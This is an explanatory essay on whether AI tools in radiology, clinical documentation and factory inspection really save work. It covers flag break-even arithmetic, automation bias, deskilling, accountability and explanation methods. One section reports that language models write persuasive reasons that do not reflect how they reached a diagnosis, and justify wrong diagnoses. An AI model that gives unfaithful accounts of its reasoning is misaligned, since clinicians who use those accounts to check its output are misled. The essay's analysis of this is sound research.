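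It may matter more whether the tool removes a step from someone's work. The note-writer removes typing, and the mental-health chatbot removes some of the questions a clinician would have to ask. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* found that pathologists at three English centres ordered an extra laboratory stain significantly less often when an AI system helped them examine tissue for cancer, and that the average report at one centre was ready 30 hours sooner. The sepsis alert, by contrast, seems to have added a task and removed none. A flag on a head scan does the same if the radiologist still reads every slice.

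The effort needed to check an AI's output also depends on where the evidence is. A doctor reviewing a draft note can compare it with what she remembers of the conversation. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to go and look at the child. The engineer with the pump may have to walk across the plant with a meter.

Timing probably matters too. Someone managing a massive transfusion consults the protocol because she needs it, while an interruptive alert arrives during another task. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a handful of studies that differ in many ways. The transfusion study compared a program with paper in a simulator, while the sepsis study took place in a working emergency department, and these differences alone might explain part of the contrast. To test the explanations, researchers would have to vary one feature, such as whether the alert interrupts, and keep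 the model the same.

### The break-even point for a flag

A tool that flags scans saves time overall only if it saves the radiologist more time than she spends checking its flags. In the thousand-scan example, the model flags 67 scans. Suppose she spends three extra minutes on each flag, going back to the images, looking for what the model might have reacted to, and deciding whether she agrees. (An explanation might shorten this, and fear of blame might lengthen it.) Checking the flags then takes 67 × 3 = 201 minutes, or about 12 seconds per scan when spread over all 1,000, so the tool has to save her more than 12 seconds on the average scan to make up for it.

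In general, the break-even saving per scan is the share of scans flagged multiplied by the extra time per flag. The share flagged is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. Because bleeds are rare, the second term dominates, and the result depends mostly on specificity. The table keeps the 20 bleeds and the 90% sensitivity and varies the rest.

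| Specificity | Flags per 1,000 scans | Break-even at 1 minute per flag | At 3 minutes | At 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28 | 1.7 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 95% | 67 | 4 seconds | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 116 | 7 seconds | 21 seconds | 35 seconds |

Even twelve seconds must come from some part of the radiologist's work. If she reads every scan as thoroughly as she would without the tool, as the regulator expects, a tool that only flags scans cannot save her any reading time. It may move an urgent scan up the queue so that she reads it sooner, which can matter a great deal to the patient, but she still has to read the others.

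The obvious way to save time is to spend about 13 seconds less on each of the 933 unflagged scans. She would then be relying on the absence of a flag, and two of those scans contain a bleed. A hospital could also have fewer people read each scan, as screening trials have done.

Published time savings sometimes leave out the time spent checking the model. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that a model interpreted head scans about 59 minutes sooner than radiologists did. That comparison doesn't measure how long a radiologist takes when she has to check the model, and a hospital that waits for her report before treating the patient won't gain the full 59 minutes.

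*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), which covers 61,704 head scans that radiologists read remotely, suggests that checking an AI tool's flags takes time. The study took place in the US veterans' health system and its authors had no industry funding, according to *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation* (2024), a dataset record from the Radiological Society of North America. The tool's specificity was 92.1%, but because only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, 79% of its flags were wrong.

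Before the hospitals had the tool, radiologists took an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds to read a scan without a bleed. Afterwards, they took 75 seconds longer (9 minutes 40 seconds) if the tool had wrongly flagged the scan, and 13 seconds longer (8 minutes 38 seconds) if it had not. There is no sign here that radiologists were rushing through the unflagged scans.

In the thousand-scan example, 75 extra seconds on each of the 49 false flags would add about an hour. The 13 extra seconds on each of the 931 unflagged scans without a bleed would add 202 minutes, more than three times as much. On average, a bleed-free scan would take 16 seconds longer than before.

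This probably overstates the delay the tool caused. The two periods were at least seven months apart, and other changes in between could have slowed the reading by 13 seconds. Scans that trigger false alarms may also contain things that resemble blood, which would have slowed a careful radiologist even without the tool. The researchers conclude that the lost time may outweigh the tool's benefits where scan volumes are high and bleeds are rare. A hospital might still accept the delay if the tool finds bleeds that its radiologists would miss.

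The result can be very different for the engineer. Suppose a plant monitors 1,000 pump-weeks, gets 67 alarms, and spends 40 minutes checking each one, or about 45 hours in total. If the alarms replace a weekly ten-minute inspection of each pump, the plant saves about 167 hours of inspection and comes out well ahead, as long as the inspections weren't catching faults that the model misses. If the engineer still has to do the inspections, the 45 hours are added to her work.

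### What workload ratings leave out

A lower workload score can mean that a tool took over some of the work, or that the worker stopped checking. Two doctors might use the same note-writing tool, one comparing every line of the draft with what the patient told her and the other glancing at it and signing. The second doctor will probably report less mental demand, effort and time pressure on the NASA-TLX. She may rate her own performance just as highly, since she doesn't know about the errors she let through. Her scores would then make the tool look beneficial, even though her workload was lower because she didn't check the draft carefully.

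Gong and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They cite Bainbridge (1983), who argued that automation often leaves people to monitor it, which can be more demanding than the work it replaced. They also cite Endsley and Kiris (1995) on how people who monitor a machine lose track of the situation and get worse at noticing its mistakes. But none of the 21 studies measured automation bias or loss of vigilance with a validated instrument. To tell the two doctors apart, a study would need to record which errors people caught as well as how hard the work felt.

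The questionnaire is also designed to rate a task, while fatigue builds up over months. The note-writing studies typically followed people for 8 to 12 weeks, and some lasted a single session. The tool is still new to people in that time, and enthusiasm could lower their ratings. These studies don't show whether clinicians who have approved thousands of drafts still read them carefully, or whether careful reading has become a burden of its own. Gong and colleagues call for studies longer than a year. None of the three imaging studies in their review measured burnout, so the review lacks even short-term evidence on burnout among radiologists.

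Most participants were volunteers and early adopters, who presumably expected the tools to help. In one study in the review, the researchers picked enthusiastic "champions" at a health system that had invested in the tool's maker. The largest study enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its main burnout result comes from the 265 who completed surveys both before and after.

In the emergency-department study, the average NASA-TLX score fell from 72 to 32 after the tool arrived, one of the biggest drops reported for any AI tool in real clinical work. But of 329 clinicians, only 25 answered the first survey and 15 the second, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 used the tool, and anyone who had tried it and given up had little reason to respond. Kashiouris and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. Their editing times, which come from computer records rather than volunteers'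 ratings, show no such improvement.

Finally, an employer can take up the time a tool saves by raising targets. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans in an eight-hour shift, at eight minutes each, and a tool cuts this to seven minutes. She could finish an hour early or take proper breaks. But if her manager raises the target to 68 scans, she works almost as long as before, makes eight more decisions that she has to answer for, and deals with more flags. A questionnaire about a typical scan would still show an improvement, even if she went home more tired. Gong and colleagues' tables don't record whether targets or caseloads changed during the studies.

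## What decides whether a worker checks an output or accepts it?

A radiologist with a daily target can't examine every output equally closely. Presumably, she checks an output when the check seems worth the effort.

### When a check pays

Let *c* be the cost of checking an output, *p* the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss the worker would bear if she accepted a wrong output. She pays c every time she checks. She avoids L only if the output is wrong and she notices, which has a probability of p × q. So checking pays when

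c < p × q × L.

Both sides must be in the same unit, such as minutes. A loss of 60 minutes means she would give up an hour to avoid it.

In the thousand-scan example, the radiologist has to open every scan anyway, so she only chooses how closely to look. Suppose a careful check takes two extra minutes and catches 80% of the model's errors. Checking all 67 flags would take her 134 minutes, and she would catch about 39 of the 49 false ones, or one every 3.4 minutes. Checking flags therefore saves her time if dealing with the consequences of accepting a false one would take her longer than that. It easily could, since she might have to phone the stroke team again and correct her report.

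Checking the 933 unflagged scans would take her 1,866 minutes, and on average she would find 1.6 of the two missed bleeds. That is about 1,170 minutes, or more than 19 hours, per bleed found. Missing a bleed would have to be about 340 times as bad for her as accepting a false flag before checking the unflagged scans was as worthwhile as checking the flagged ones.

The table shows how large L must be for a check to pay, and how this changes with the other quantities.

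| Change to the example | Flagged scan | Unflagged scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 minutes | 1,170 minutes |
| A check takes 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 580 minutes |
| A check reveals only 40% of errors | 6.8 minutes | 2,330 minutes |
| 100 scans in 1,000 show a bleed | 7.5 minutes | 220 minutes |

Explanations could lower c if they show the radiologist where to look. In the last row, the gap is narrower because bleeds are common, so a flag is more likely to be right and the absence of one is more likely to be wrong.

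L counts only what the worker herself stands to lose from a missed bleed, including her distress, the blame, and any penalty from a jury or employer. It leaves out the harm to the patient, so a check can be well worth making for the patient's sake but not for the worker's. A missed bleed can kill, and most people would happily spend 20 hours of a radiologist's time to prevent a death. The worker may also expect most misses to have no consequences for her. If only one in ten does, her loss in that case must be ten times as large, nearly five working weeks, to justify the check.

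The engineer with the pump needs about 40 minutes for a check. With the same error rates, she should check an alarm if acting on a false one would waste more than 68 minutes of her time, and replacing a healthy bearing could easily take that long. She should test a pump that has raised no alarm only if she would lose at least about 390 hours by missing a fault.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026), also treat reliance on AI as a choice. They argue that people accept wrong advice partly because they weigh the effort of verifying it against the ease of accepting it. On this view, overreliance needn't be a failure of reasoning. But the formula depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the worker has a fair idea of p and that seeing the output doesn't disturb her own judgement.

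### Wrong advice about an image

In the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

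Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. These figures don't include accuracy without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions having helped.

This could be automation bias or a reasonable saving of effort. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so p must have looked small. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. With L close to zero, even a small effort may not seem worthwhile. But the radiologists had the images in front of them and had to grade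 them anyway, so checking took little extra effort. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't vary the stakes.

Small, plausible errors can also mislead workers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's grades by one category, a small enough change to remain plausible. According to a summary of *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw no explanation.

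Experienced workers are usually less swayed by wrong AI outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers gave scans that the AI had wrongly flagged a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found a similar difference. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held steady.

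These results fit the formula, since a more experienced reader has a higher q and probably a lower c. But even the most senior radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

### When the model misses something

If workers behave as the formula suggests, they will check what the AI flags but accept its output when it misses something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with an AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly marked.

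On cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. But on cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with the tool than without it, as their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on the full study, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false suspicious area without the AI tool. Only two did so with it, although the tool had placed three marks on the images. Those marks had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, which also fits the idea that people examine flags.

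Cancer was far more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. The tool had treated 20 of the 60 cases as negative, and 14 of those (70%) had cancer. In ordinary screening, that share would be tiny. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), assumes that about 0.4% of all women screened in North America have the disease. A reader could reasonably trust an unmarked mammogram at work, but the same habit would usually have led her to miss a cancer in this experiment. The AI reading also always came second, so the order may have had some effect.

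Still, the formula doesn't seem to explain everything. The eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations (steady looks at one spot) per second on the missed cancers with the tool and 0.47 without it. That 6% drop seems too small to account for a loss of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Perhaps the readers looked at nearly the same things with the tool as without it, but judged them differently because the tool had not marked them. If so, the missing mark lowered q even for a reader willing to check.

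Outside the laboratory, radiologists may err the other way and dismiss a model's flags too readily. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists recalled the woman for further tests in 4.6% of cases, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged it, they recalled 14.2%, and 3.4% of those had cancer. This difference could reflect underreliance on the AI, but the cancer rate among recalled women would also be higher if the radiologists recalled only the most suspicious of the AI's cases. Follow-up of the women they did not recall would be needed to show how many cancers they dismissed.

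### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because the physician may have to work through the whole case again. Randomised trials have begun to test how physicians respond when such advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

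Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points lower in the flawed-advice group.

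The physicians could choose whether to consult the tool, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. As Sánchez notes, the trial included no untrained physicians, so it shows that the course did not prevent the harm, but it cannot show whether the course reduced it. The cases were also fictitious, so a wrong answer hurt nobody.

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), both groups of physicians received flawed advice on three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate each answer was likely to be, in effect an estimate of p, and it scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

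People can also be too slow to accept good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians failed to benefit, but they may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

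Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy because a clinician can easily check a spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the formula, a language model's user has a high c and often a low q. This would explain both why physicians accept wrong diagnoses and why they don't benefit from correct ones, but no trial has tested it directly.

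The problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Rare errors and busy shifts

As a model improves, checking its outputs becomes less rewarding. In the thousand-scan example, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a shift and carefully checks every unflagged one would find a missed bleed about once every ten shifts. Her attention would probably wander in between. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and so miss its few errors. Similarly, Wolfe says that readers of medical images miss a larger share of diseased cases when disease is rarer.

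The formula treats p and q as independent, but this evidence suggests that q falls when p does. Suppose a better model misses one bleed per 1,000 scans instead of two. The loss needed to justify checking an unflagged scan then doubles to about 2,330 minutes. If the radiologist is also half as likely to spot an error because errors are rarer, the loss needed doubles again.

A more accurate model can lead to more missed bleeds if the radiologist stops checking its output. In an invented example, her careful checks catch 80% of the original model's misses, so 0.4 bleeds per 1,000 scans go undetected. If she trusts the better model enough to stop checking, 1 bleed per 1,000 scans goes undetected. A hospital would do best with the better model and continued checks, but it can't assume that the checks will continue.

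Time pressure mainly raises c. Two minutes matter little on a quiet afternoon, but when other patients are waiting for urgent scans, they delay treatment, and the radiologist might count them as six. The loss that justifies checking an unflagged scan would then rise to about 3,500 minutes. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are rushed or overloaded, which is awkward because hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve those conditions.

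The field evidence is less alarming on this point. In the study of head scans in US veterans' hospitals, radiologists spent slightly longer on unflagged scans after the tool was introduced, though reading time is only a crude measure of care.

### Losing the skill to check

A worker's q depends on her skill, and she may lose some of that skill if a model does the searching for her. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools that mark suspicious growths on the screen can raise this share. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

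As Sánchez describes the study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using an AI tool. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and an association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

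The study's design allows other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to use the tool, and no comparison group continued without it, so detection may have been falling anyway or varying with the season. The patients may also have differed, because doctors with an AI tool might use it for some patients and not others, and those examined without it may be less likely to have adenomas. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less patiently because they had grown used to the tool's marks, and a reminder might fix that. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question and treats the result as an early signal.

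If the effect is real, it matters even in a hospital where the tool never breaks down, because finding what the tool missed takes the same skill as working without it. Suppose the radiologist's q fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, from 0.8 to about 0.63. The smallest loss that justifies checking an unflagged scan would rise from 1,170 to about 1,480 minutes. Even if she kept checking every scan, she would catch fewer of the model's misses, and she would have little chance to notice the decline because nobody tells her about most of the bleeds she overlooks.

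### Does having to answer for a decision help?

An obvious way to encourage checking is to raise L by holding people accountable. It matters whether they answer for how a decision turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how they made it (*process accountability*). Under outcome accountability, a radiologist faces questions when a patient with a missed bleed gets worse. Under process accountability, she may have to show how she examined any scan, even one that she and the model both got right.

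The formula suggests why the distinction matters for rare errors. For an unflagged scan, p × q is about 0.0017. Raising L by 100 minutes therefore makes a check worth only about ten seconds more to her. Now suppose that a supervisor reviews a share *a* of her scans and that a skipped check costs her *S* when the supervisor finds out. Checking pays when

c < p × q × L + a × S.

If the supervisor reviews one scan in 20 and S is 40 minutes, the second term alone is worth two minutes, which is enough to offset all the time a check takes. This term also doesn't shrink as the model improves. But the review only works if the supervisor can tell a careful check from a glance. Otherwise the radiologist can satisfy it by ticking a box, without raising q.

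*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments from long before these tools existed and concluded that accountability improves judgement only under particular conditions. People think most carefully when they learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached their judgement and whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to lean towards them. A radiologist who knows that her manager is proud of the new AI tool might therefore find agreeing with it easier to defend.

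In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This complicates the case for process accountability, because accuracy is an outcome. But the participants knew that the experimenters could see their errors, while a radiologist may never hear about a bleed she missed. Outcome accountability might work well only where errors are discovered quickly.

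There is less evidence from current AI. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch says that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help decrease automation bias. However, neither his experiment nor the language-model trials varied accountability. Experiments on reliance also tend to involve people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies, 20 of which used novices.

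For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people who build software at a Danish company, about a year after it introduced AI tools that write code. The company makes software for public health, government administration and taxation, where failures can have legal or safety consequences and auditors ask how the work was done.

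Alami and colleagues conclude that anxiety about being accountable for AI output leads software engineers to do extra verification. All ten engineers in their sample expressed this anxiety, and seven described a heavier mental load. One explained, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it." Another thought the work would go a lot faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

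We would expect this if accountability raises L, but the study can't show that accountability made the code safer. The researchers did not count the errors that the engineers caught or compare them with engineers who were less accountable. Only one participant described reading line by line. The participants were volunteers from a single firm with an unusually strong culture of quality, and the researchers' interview guide included a question about how it feels to be responsible for code one did not write, which may have prompted participants to think about responsibility.

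Accountability didn't always lead to checking, either. A test engineer refused to connect the AI to other systems because he feared losing his job. A senior programme manager had heard colleagues say they avoided the tools altogether because they didn't know what the rules allowed. When a worker can't estimate p and expects a large L, not using the tool may be her safest choice, even if its output would usually have been right.

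One engineer began each day by writing code by hand because he believed he would otherwise lose the skill. A business unit head said that if an AI develops a feature and nobody knows how it broke the requirements down into tasks, the company can't explain this to its auditors. Process accountability can make people document their own checks, but they can't account for steps inside the model that they never saw.

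## Do explanations make a model's output easier to verify?

Developers try to supply some of those missing steps by adding an explanation to the output. When a model flags a scan that the radiologist read as normal, an explanation might show her whether harmless calcium or a faint patch she overlooked triggered the flag. But in most experiments so far, explanations have made people follow the model more often without making them better at noticing its mistakes, with the clearest exception coming from a factory.

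### Four kinds of explanation

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. One common method, GradCAM, uses a late layer of a neural network, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of detected patterns. It weights each pattern by how strongly that pattern affects the score for the predicted diagnosis, adds the weighted patterns together, and lays the result over the image. A radiologist can then see whether the output was influenced by the brain or by a metal clip beside it. The map shows which area mattered but not what the model identified there, so calcium and fresh blood in the same place could produce the same map.

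*Feature attributions* do a similar job for a list of measurements. Each measurement gets a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Many of these methods use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a pump, the "team" is the set of sensor readings, and the "winnings" are the difference between the forecast for this pump and the forecast the model would give if it knew none of the readings. The software reveals the readings to the model one at a time, notes how much the forecast changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. For reading *i* out of *n*, the formula is

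φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here *S* is a set of readings that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of readings in it, and v(S) is the forecast when the model is given only those readings. The sum runs over every such set, and the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the readings in S come before *i*.

With two sensors there are only two orders. The table gives the chance of a bearing failure according to two invented models.

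| What the model knows | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading | 10% | 10% |
| Vibration only | 40% | 55% |
| Temperature only | 20% | 35% |
| Both readings | 80% | 80% |

In the first model, vibration adds 30 points if it comes first (from 10% to 40%) and 60 if it comes second (from 20% to 80%), so its Shapley value is the average, 45 points. Temperature adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full 70-point rise from 10% to 80%. The engineer learns that the vibration reading mattered more, which is a good reason to check that the sensor isn't loose.

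The second model has the same Shapley values, 45 and 25, although it works differently. If the temperature reading turns out to be false and the engineer discards it, the forecast drops to 40% in the first model and 55% in the second. She can't tell from the attributions which of these would happen, or whether the bearing is worn. With many sensors, the software also has to estimate the Shapley values, because 20 readings can form more than a million sets. Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with typical values, and the choice of values can change the attributions.

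A third method is to show *similar past cases*. The model turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, and the software finds the old images with the closest numbers. Someone has already established what those patients had, so the comparison can bring in evidence from outside the model's output. Its usefulness depends on how the software selects the cases. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people three similar images that all had the same diagnosis as the model's output. When the model mistook a mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, people therefore saw three real melanomas beside it. Three old vibration traces from pumps that failed could mislead an engineer in the same way if the 17 next closest came from pumps that kept running without trouble. She would learn more from seeing all 20 with their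 outcomes.

Finally, a language model can write out *reasons*. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images, justify a separate model's diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients itself and explain its answer step by step. A reader can easily check some statements in these explanations, such as that the patient has several masses in the liver, but it is much harder to check whether the findings justify the diagnosis.

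### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation has *fidelity* if it reflects what actually produced the output, and *plausibility* if it seems convincing to the user. If a model flags a brain scan and its heat map highlights a metal clip instead of the brain, the map may be faithful but implausible. It is still useful, because it gives the radiologist a reason to ignore the flag. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations rarely improve decisions, treats this as the best case for an explanation of how a model decides, because it exposes an obvious mismatch between what the model did and what it should have done. An explanation with high plausibility and low fidelity is dangerous, because the user then accepts an output for reasons unrelated to how the model produced it.

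Two methods can explain the same output differently. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They showed each clinician the three main factors behind an alert according to each of two attribution methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it.

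The clinicians were not very concerned about such discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate, but the researchers had deliberately chosen accurate alerts. On a ward, a nurse has to decide whether to believe an alert before she knows if it is right, and an explanation that points to the wrong vital sign could waste her time or lead her to dismiss the alert.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so those reasons could reflect how the first model reached its diagnosis only by chance. GPT-4V also wrote justifications for wrong diagnoses. In one case the first model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V cited asymmetry, a real warning sign of melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." The researchers found that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited warning signs that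 were only partly present or hard to see.

Reasons from the model that made the diagnosis may be closer to the truth, but they aren't a reliable record of how it reached the diagnosis either. In Spitzer and colleagues' example, GPT-4 names the disease in its first sentences and then lists its reasons. A language model writes from beginning to end, so those reasons can't have helped to produce the diagnosis. Even reasoning written before an answer may leave out something that influenced it. A researcher could test for this by giving a model the same case twice, once with an added note that the referring doctor suspects cancer. If the diagnosis changes to cancer but the explanation mentions only the scan, the explanation has left out the note that changed the diagnosis.

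Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that language models' explanations can misrepresent how the models reached their decisions. This makes the explanations of little use for verifying a model's reasoning. It seems safest for a radiologist to read an explanation as an argument for the diagnosis, which she can judge on its merits, and not as an account of how the model reached it.

### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital

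The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had one. With each picture, they saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly fine). A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays, seven of which had one. They too saw a score, either alone or with a heat map.

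| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

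The factory workers with heat maps followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones, and they took no longer. On average, they even did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty images caught and the share of good ones passed) of 95.6%.

The radiologists were also more accurate with the heat map, but they overruled fewer wrong outputs and did not find more lesions. The averages in the table imply that the whole improvement came from clear x-rays, of which they wrongly called about 32% abnormal without the map and 23% with it. Radiologists who saw only a score often rejected the AI's correct judgement that an x-ray was clear, and the heat map seems to have made them more willing to accept it.

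The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment (two misses and three false alarms), so one or two unusual images could considerably change the percentages for wrong outputs. Senoner and colleagues report that the factory workers' improvement at overruling errors was statistically significant, but give no such test for the radiologists' decline.

### Reasons that persuade

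Xu and colleagues tested explanations on 623 untrained members of the public, who tried to tell melanomas from moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

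| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar past cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

When people saw written reasons with the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Much of this came from the prediction itself, which without any explanation raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 when wrong. The reasons added about 4.8 points to the benefit and 6.5 to the harm. The extra harm was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the kinds of explanation were not. The reasons seem to have simply made people more inclined to agree with the AI.

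That inclination helped because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table held for a worse model, adding written reasons to the bare prediction would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. Few hospitals would buy a model that bad, but even an accurate model can be wrong about most of its flags, as in the thousand-scan example. Radiologists wouldn't respond exactly as the public did, but persuasive explanations for those flags could easily do harm.

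People also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation, and participants trusted written reasons more than heat maps even when the quality was low. Non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the study's later publication in Nature Medicine.

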